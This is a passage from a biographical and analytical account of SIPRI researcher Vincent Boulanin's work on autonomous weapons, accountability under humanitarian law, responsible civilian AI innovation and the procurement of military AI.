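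Boulanin, Davison and colleagues published the results a year later in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020). One co-author was Netta Goussac, a lawyer whom the magazine Line of Defence (2021) described as a former ICRC legal adviser and an associate senior researcher at SIPRI. She is now a senior researcher in Boulanin's programme, and the two co-wrote a report on military procurement in 2026.

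Boulanin and his co-authors kept the 2017 study's focus on selecting and attacking targets. They were mainly concerned that something in the surroundings triggers an autonomous weapon, so the person who switches it on does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. That person must still be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and able to limit them as the law requires. They proposed controls on the weapon itself, on the environment and on the way people supervise the weapon.

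The crew of a warship with a gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles can control it in three ways. They can limit the gun to targets that move like missiles and switch it on only while the threat lasts. They can declare a zone that civilian ships and aircraft must stay out of. An operator can also watch the system and stop it. If many missiles arrive at once, the operator has no time to judge each shot, so the limits on the gun and the zone around the ship must be stricter.

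Weapons that attack people are much harder to control in this way. A soldier becomes a protected person on surrendering, and neither a target profile nor a fence can reliably account for that change. Boulanin and his co-authors concluded that such weapons would probably need close human supervision in every case, or direct remote control, which would mean they were no longer autonomous. They also warned that if a person approves a machine's choice of target without scrutiny, the weapon is in effect autonomous even though someone presses the button.

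Supervision takes more people than the word "unmanned" suggests. The authors cite a formula from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run unmanned vehicles safely:

N<sub>h</sub> = N<sub>v</sub> + N<sub>p</sub> + 1

N<sub>h</sub> is the number of people, N<sub>v</sub> the number of vehicles and N<sub>p</sub> the number of payloads they carry. The extra person is a safety officer. One drone with one payload needs three people. Ten such drones would need 21, which removes much of the staff savings that make swarms attractive.

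A serious objection to this approach is that supervision may give people control in name only. Operators can lose concentration, trust the machine too much or fail to understand a situation in time to intervene, and an enemy can jam their link to the machine. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* goes further, arguing that sharing decisions between people and machines is a foundational legal and ethical challenge, more than a set of problems to solve.

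Boulanin and colleagues accept that human supervision is weak and reply that it should almost never be the only safeguard. If jamming is likely, the weapon needs a narrower list of targets and a mechanism that shuts it down when it leaves its area. This is a good answer at sea, where a navy can often keep civilians away, but a poor one in a city, where Boulanin and colleagues admit that controlling the environment will be difficult. Their argument implies that commanders should not use the weapon there unless the remaining controls are enough.

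Others took up the scheme. The Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* presents it as a blended approach to regulation, and *Operationalising human control*, an article on the military education site Grounded Curiosity, applies it to training and to the speed at which weapons should operate. States were slower to act on it. Acheson and Pytlak (2022), in *Autonomous weapons and questions of ethics, control, and accountability*, reported from the June CCW talks that governments agreed on much of the substance but not on whether the rules should be binding.

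### Taking the case to the UN in 2021

In 2021 Boulanin also wrote about regulating military AI for a wider readership, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine on nuclear weapons and other global dangers. On 17 May he spoke at a virtual meeting in New York on emerging technologies and international security. He covered the technologies' trends, opportunities and risks, and how states could govern them effectively and inclusively. The other speakers were two senior UN officials, Maria-Francesca Spatolisano and Izumi Nakamitsu, who heads the UN's disarmament work.

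The event was an Arria-formula meeting, although SIPRI described it in a headline as a briefing of the UN Security Council. Council members use these informal meetings, which the Venezuelan ambassador Diego Arria began in 1992, to hear from outside experts, but they cannot adopt decisions at them. The missions of China, Egypt, Kenya, Mexico, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates organised this one. The invitation shows that diplomats from several regions wanted to hear Boulanin's views.

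### Who answers for unlawful harm

A month later, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) published *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. States agreed that autonomous weapons must comply with humanitarian law, but they disputed what limits the existing rules impose, or had not examined the question closely. According to SIPRI, the study was meant to help them form and express a view, especially on how people and machines must interact. Laura Bruun is now a researcher in Boulanin's programme and has since written with the lawyer Marta Bo about bias in military AI.

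Timing is one difficulty. A commander must judge whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm, but an autonomous weapon may strike hours after launch, when the surroundings have changed. The 2020 report had already argued that decisions made during design or planning cannot replace a person's judgement about the specific attack.

Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, then asked what happens when the use of such a weapon violates the law. Bo is an associate senior researcher at SIPRI who also published the study through the University of Amsterdam and the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague. The three researchers started from the accepted view that a machine cannot be held accountable, but thought diplomats had paid too little attention to how people would be held accountable.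 They examined state responsibility, individual criminal responsibility and the difficulty of investigating suspected violations.

If a weapon programmed to find tanks destroys a bus, the attack is not necessarily unlawful, because the law allows some incidental harm to civilians. If it was unlawful, the state is responsible for what its armed forces did. Convicting an individual of a war crime is harder, because prosecutors usually have to prove intent or knowledge. The commander may have expected the weapon to hit only tanks, the operator may have followed instructions, and the programmer may not have known where the army would use it. Investigators would also have to find out whether the software, the launch decision or a change in the surroundings caused the strike.

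In *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability*, written for the ICRC's law and policy blog, Boulanin and Bo (2023) argued that studying how the law assigns responsibility after a violation also helps to identify what it should require beforehand. For instance, if a court would ask whether the commander could have foreseen the strike on the bus, a rule could require commanders to understand the weapon well enough to foresee such strikes, and armies to record who decided what. That would make it harder for everyone involved to blame the machine. In most cases, though, a state would still investigate its own forces.

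## Directing the Governance of AI Programme, 2023 to 2026

Boulanin became a programme director in early 2023, most likely between mid-February and the start of April. On 16 February he chaired a session on AI in nuclear forces at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a meeting of governments, companies and researchers in The Hague. SIPRI listed him there as a senior researcher. SIPRI announced a joint project with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) on 3 April, according to its *Annual Review 2023* (2024), and in the announcement it called him "Programme Director".

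It is less clear when SIPRI created the programme. SIPRI's *Annual Report for 2022* (2023), which the institute's director signed on 3 February 2023, covers the plans for the UN project but does not mention an AI programme. A caption in the *Annual Review* calls Boulanin the programme's director under a photograph from the February summit, but SIPRI wrote the caption later and may have used his newer title. SIPRI's web pages for his older publications also show his current post, so they do not help date the programme. In September 2026 SIPRI still listed him as director on its page for his procurement report with Goussac.

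The programme's researchers study how conventional, cyber and nuclear forces might use AI, what risks that creates, and how law, arms control and responsible research could reduce them. The remit also covers possible benefits, such as help with verifying arms control. The programme's staff include Goussac, Bruun and Alexander Blanchard, a senior researcher whose fields range from digital ethics to just war theory. Boulanin's own interests extend beyond weapons, and in December 2023 he and his SIPRI colleague Kyungmee Kim published a study of AI and climate security.

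The EU pays for the project with UNODA. SIPRI's accounts list funders only for the institute as a whole. Its turnover grew from about 85 million Swedish kronor in 2018 to about 112 million in 2022, when external grants made up 74 per cent of the total. Swedish government agencies supplied 38.5 million kronor of project money, other governments 18.9 million, the EU 6.5 million and private foundations 6.3 million. SIPRI's researchers therefore depend heavily on project grants from governments, whose policies they also assess.

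### The turn to civilian AI

Boulanin and Verbruggen had found in 2017 that civilian companies led innovation in autonomy, so controls on arms producers alone would miss much of the technology. In 2020 he was lead author of a SIPRI report on responsible research and innovation in AI. In responsible innovation, researchers and companies look for harm their work could cause, estimate how likely and serious it is, and change the design or release before the technology spreads. SIPRI and UNODA concluded from their earlier work that people in civilian AI were too often unaware that its misuse could threaten peace, and unsure what they could do about it, according to UNODA's *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*.

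The joint project was meant to last three years and was aimed mainly at students. Boulanin ran SIPRI's side and Charles Ovink, a political affairs officer, ran UNODA's. They produced a podcast, which had ten episodes in 2024. Its guests included the linguist Emily Bender and staff from Google DeepMind and the robot maker Boston Dynamics. A handbook followed in July 2025, with classroom activities that professors can use to get students to think about how others might misuse their research. Boulanin also wrote an article on military AI for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in May 2025 with the roboticist Ludovic Righetti, one of the project's advisers.

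Boulanin, Ovink and Jules Palayer, who also co-wrote the handbook, set out the full argument in November 2025 in SIPRI's *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*. They drew on published research and more than 20 events, including six closed meetings with companies and five workshops for graduate students.

They define misuse as using a technology in a way its creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. Shortly before Slovakia's 2023 election, when parties were supposed to stay silent in the media, someone released a fake recording of a pro-European candidate apparently discussing electoral fraud. The candidate denied it was real and later lost. Nobody has firmly established that Russia was involved, and researchers still dispute whether the recording decided the result. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that criminals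 had used its model Claude to choose which data to steal, set ransoms and write threats to victims.

Boulanin and his co-authors admit that many ordinary products have violent uses, as when Toyota's pick-up trucks became the Islamic State group's vehicle of choice. But they argue that AI differs because it lets people with little skill do things that used to require experts, and on a much larger scale. It may also make new kinds of harm possible. In one experiment, researchers showed that generative AI could design new toxic molecules.

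AI can also do damage when nobody misuses it. Social media companies' recommendation software showed people what interested them, as intended, but it also deepened political divisions. Competition over AI can worsen relations between states too. After the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China, China responded in part with a UN resolution criticising such controls.

The three authors asked experts to rate their concern about misuse from 0 to 5. The experts worried most about misuse in politics, but more of them thought generative AI had changed the nature of the threat in cyberspace than in politics. Their backgrounds affected their judgements. AI researchers tended to stress what a new model could do, while biosecurity specialists pointed out that building a biological weapon also takes money, skill and a motive.

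The experts disagreed more about speculative dangers, such as people losing control of a superintelligent system. Boulanin and his co-authors treated that scenario as highly contested, partly because some researchers expected progress in AI to slow down. Progress has not slowed since, which makes this the most outdated part of their assessment.

Boulanin argues that developers should be involved because states cannot deal with misuse alone. When the project began, he said that developers understand the technology best and "can serve as a first line of defence". He and his co-authors later added that many governments lack the staff and equipment to test AI models. Governments that have these resources often divide the work, with an economics ministry promoting AI, a cybersecurity agency handling attacks and a foreign ministry dealing with weapons. The UN has a similar problem because none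 of its bodies covers the whole subject.

### The case of the commercial drone

Commercial drones increasingly have software that lets them fly by themselves and follow a person or object, which is useful to photographers and farmers, but also to soldiers. The Chinese company DJI, the market leader, says it opposes any use of its drones as weapons, but armed forces have used them on a massive scale, above all in Ukraine.

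A manufacturer that followed the method in the 2025 report would first ask who else might want the tracking function, then choose safeguards based on how likely and how harmful their use of it would be. It could program the drone to stay out of sensitive areas, sell only to customers it has checked, prohibit weapons in its terms of use, and refuse software updates to anyone who breaks those terms. Boston Dynamics has developed ways to detect when someone has armed one of its robot dogs or is firing a weapon from it.

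A university researcher who writes an algorithm for controlling a swarm of drones and posts the code online makes it available to every army and armed group. The researcher could instead publish a less capable version, or explain the general idea and leave out the details, as the scientists behind the toxic-molecule experiment did. Few have much reason to do so, because universities promote people for publishing and seldom reward caution.

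These safeguards are more likely to stop a careless customer than an army, because a state can buy drones through intermediaries and hire engineers to remove the restrictions. Governments may not want the safeguards to work, either. Boulanin and his co-authors observe that several European countries became less worried about weaponised civilian technology after Ukraine used it to defend itself.

The definition of misuse is another weak point because it depends on what the maker wants. If DJI dropped its objection to military use, a soldier who attacked someone with one of its drones would no longer be misusing it, although the victim would be no better off. This matters in practice because the authors report that OpenAI, Google and Meta are no longer reluctant to take military contracts. Responsible innovation can help a company that wants to keep its products out of war, but it gives less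 guidance on what to do about a company that has decided to take military contracts.

### Voluntary measures and binding rules

One objection is that companies can abandon voluntary safeguards whenever these become expensive, and Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink supply much of the evidence for it. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google and Anthropic reportedly rushed to release their own products, and many of OpenAI's safety staff left because they thought the company was taking too little care. In 2025 Meta and YouTube loosened some of their restrictions. Small firms told the researchers that misuse was rarely a top priority and that they could not afford thorough checks.

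Even companies that make an effort can miss harmful uses of their models. Before releasing a model, they commonly use red-teaming, in which experts try to make it do something harmful. OpenAI's early testers looked for malware and misleading political content. Once the models were in use, the company also found people using them to advertise a dubious medical product and role-play racist fantasies.

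The authors accept the objection. They describe responsible innovation as a collective action problem, because everyone gains if all companies are careful, but each one gains by being less careful than its rivals. Companies therefore cannot solve it alone, and governments need to set minimum standards and coordinate them internationally. The authors still want to begin with responsible innovation, since it can address many kinds of risk and need not wait for a treaty. Methods for testing models are also immature, which was reportedly one reason the EU made its code of practice for general-purpose AI voluntary.

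This is a reasonable answer, but their recommendations are weaker than their diagnosis. They ask states to support teaching, independent testing and advice for small firms. They ask companies to explain how they assess risks, share what they learn and let approved outsiders test models with the safety restrictions removed. None of the recommendations would make these steps compulsory, although the authors had concluded that voluntary action was not enough.

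The law has since gone further than they described. They wrote that companies would face no fines for ignoring the EU's code. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now fine providers of general-purpose models for breaking the AI Act itself, by up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. European officials can use these fines to put pressure on companies, but only those that do business in the EU.

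Any standards will also have to cover AI agents, which can pursue a task for a long time without direct human guidance. Boulanin and his co-authors thought agents needed their own safeguards and methods of assessment. They also thought it was "mission-critical" for governments and international bodies to keep track of agents. Testing whether a chatbot will answer a dangerous question is little help in predicting what an agent might do over many steps.

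### Buying military AI

Boulanin kept working on military AI throughout the project. In February 2023 he and the international lawyer Dustin Lewis published an article on "responsible reliance" in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. The debate had centred on the person operating a system, and they wanted it to also cover how the people who design, develop and use military AI rely on one another. In 2024 he became a high-level expert for the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government had announced at the Hague summit. He also contributed a chapter on AI and military decisions to a handbook published that year.

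His most developed recent work on the subject is about procurement, the process by which armed forces decide what they need, choose a supplier, and test and accept the product. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue that states can use procurement to turn general promises about AI into specific requirements before anyone uses a system in war. States have made many such promises, including at the REAIM summits and within NATO, but most discussion has focused on how soldiers should use the technology once they have it.

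Armed forces are under pressure to buy AI faster. The US Air Force's F-35 fighter was conceived in the mid-1990s and the first aircraft arrived in 2011, but in Ukraine an advantage from new software can disappear within months because the enemy adapts. In January 2026 the US Secretary of War told his department to become an "AI-first" force. Companies also encourage speed, and Goussac and Boulanin note that OpenAI and others have stressed the need to stay ahead of China.

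Goussac and Boulanin argue that some of the changes that make procurement faster could also make it more careful, although officials may see legal and ethical checks as an obstacle to speed. Officials who work closely with a supplier can ask whether they need AI for the task, and buying software in stages lets them make someone responsible for the decision at each stage. Goussac and Boulanin stress that faster procurement will be more careful only if states design the process that way.

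Suppose an army wants software that identifies vehicles in drone footage. Before inviting bids, it would specify the error rate it will accept and how it will test the software. The contract would require the supplier to hand over its test results and would set out who is accountable if the software fails. The army would also need its own experts to check the supplier's claims. If it raised these questions only after delivery, it might have to pay for a redesign or accept a product that does not meet its commitments.

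The two researchers recommend that states write their existing commitments on military AI into their procurement rules, publish what they expect from suppliers, and discuss procurement in international talks. Publishing these expectations would particularly help technology start-ups that have never sold to an army.

For the SIPRI study, they reviewed public documents and research, held a closed workshop and interviewed officials and other experts. They found it difficult to establish whether states were applying their commitments when buying AI. Their argument is therefore about what procurement could achieve, as they have little evidence yet of how well it works. They also leave some of the hardest problems for later, including trade secrets, opaque systems, and officials who lack the technical knowledge to question a supplier.

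### Companies in war and in policymaking

The programme concentrated on these suppliers in the autumn of 2026. On 9 and 10 September it hosted a closed meeting in Stockholm on how states and companies can make sure that military AI is lawful. Participants included officials from defence and foreign ministries, company representatives, and experts from the ICRC and NATO (SIPRI 2026). The meeting is part of a larger project on how to consider humanitarian law while engineers are still designing a system, an earlier stage than the reviews of finished weapons that Boulanin studied in 2015.

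His colleagues wrote the publications that followed. In *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict*, Bruun and Bo (2026) examine when a company's staff or property may become a lawful target and when the company might be accountable for violations. These are old questions about private contractors, but AI makes them more pressing because suppliers may have to monitor and update their products during a war. Earlier in 2026, Iran struck Amazon cloud data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that also served many civilian customers.

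A month later, SIPRI published Blanchard and Bruun's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), which examines companies' influence on the rules themselves. They define regulatory capture as companies gaining undue influence over policymaking in which they take part. The question is timely because a UN General Assembly committee decided in October 2026 to hold talks on military AI in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. Many states want companies to contribute, since companies develop and maintain much of the technology and can point out unrealistic proposals.

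States insist that they alone will make the final decisions, but Blanchard and Bruun argue that formal control does not guarantee independent judgement. Governments also need to set the terms on which companies take part, and to know enough to assess what companies tell them.

The same concern applies to some of Boulanin's own evidence. He, Palayer and Ovink relied on closed meetings with AI companies and on publications from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The companies themselves were the source of their statement that safeguards had stopped many forms of misuse. Boulanin and his co-authors were aware of the danger, and advised governments to obtain independent expertise so that corporate interests would not steer government decisions. The public testing centres they proposed would let officials and researchers check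 such claims themselves.
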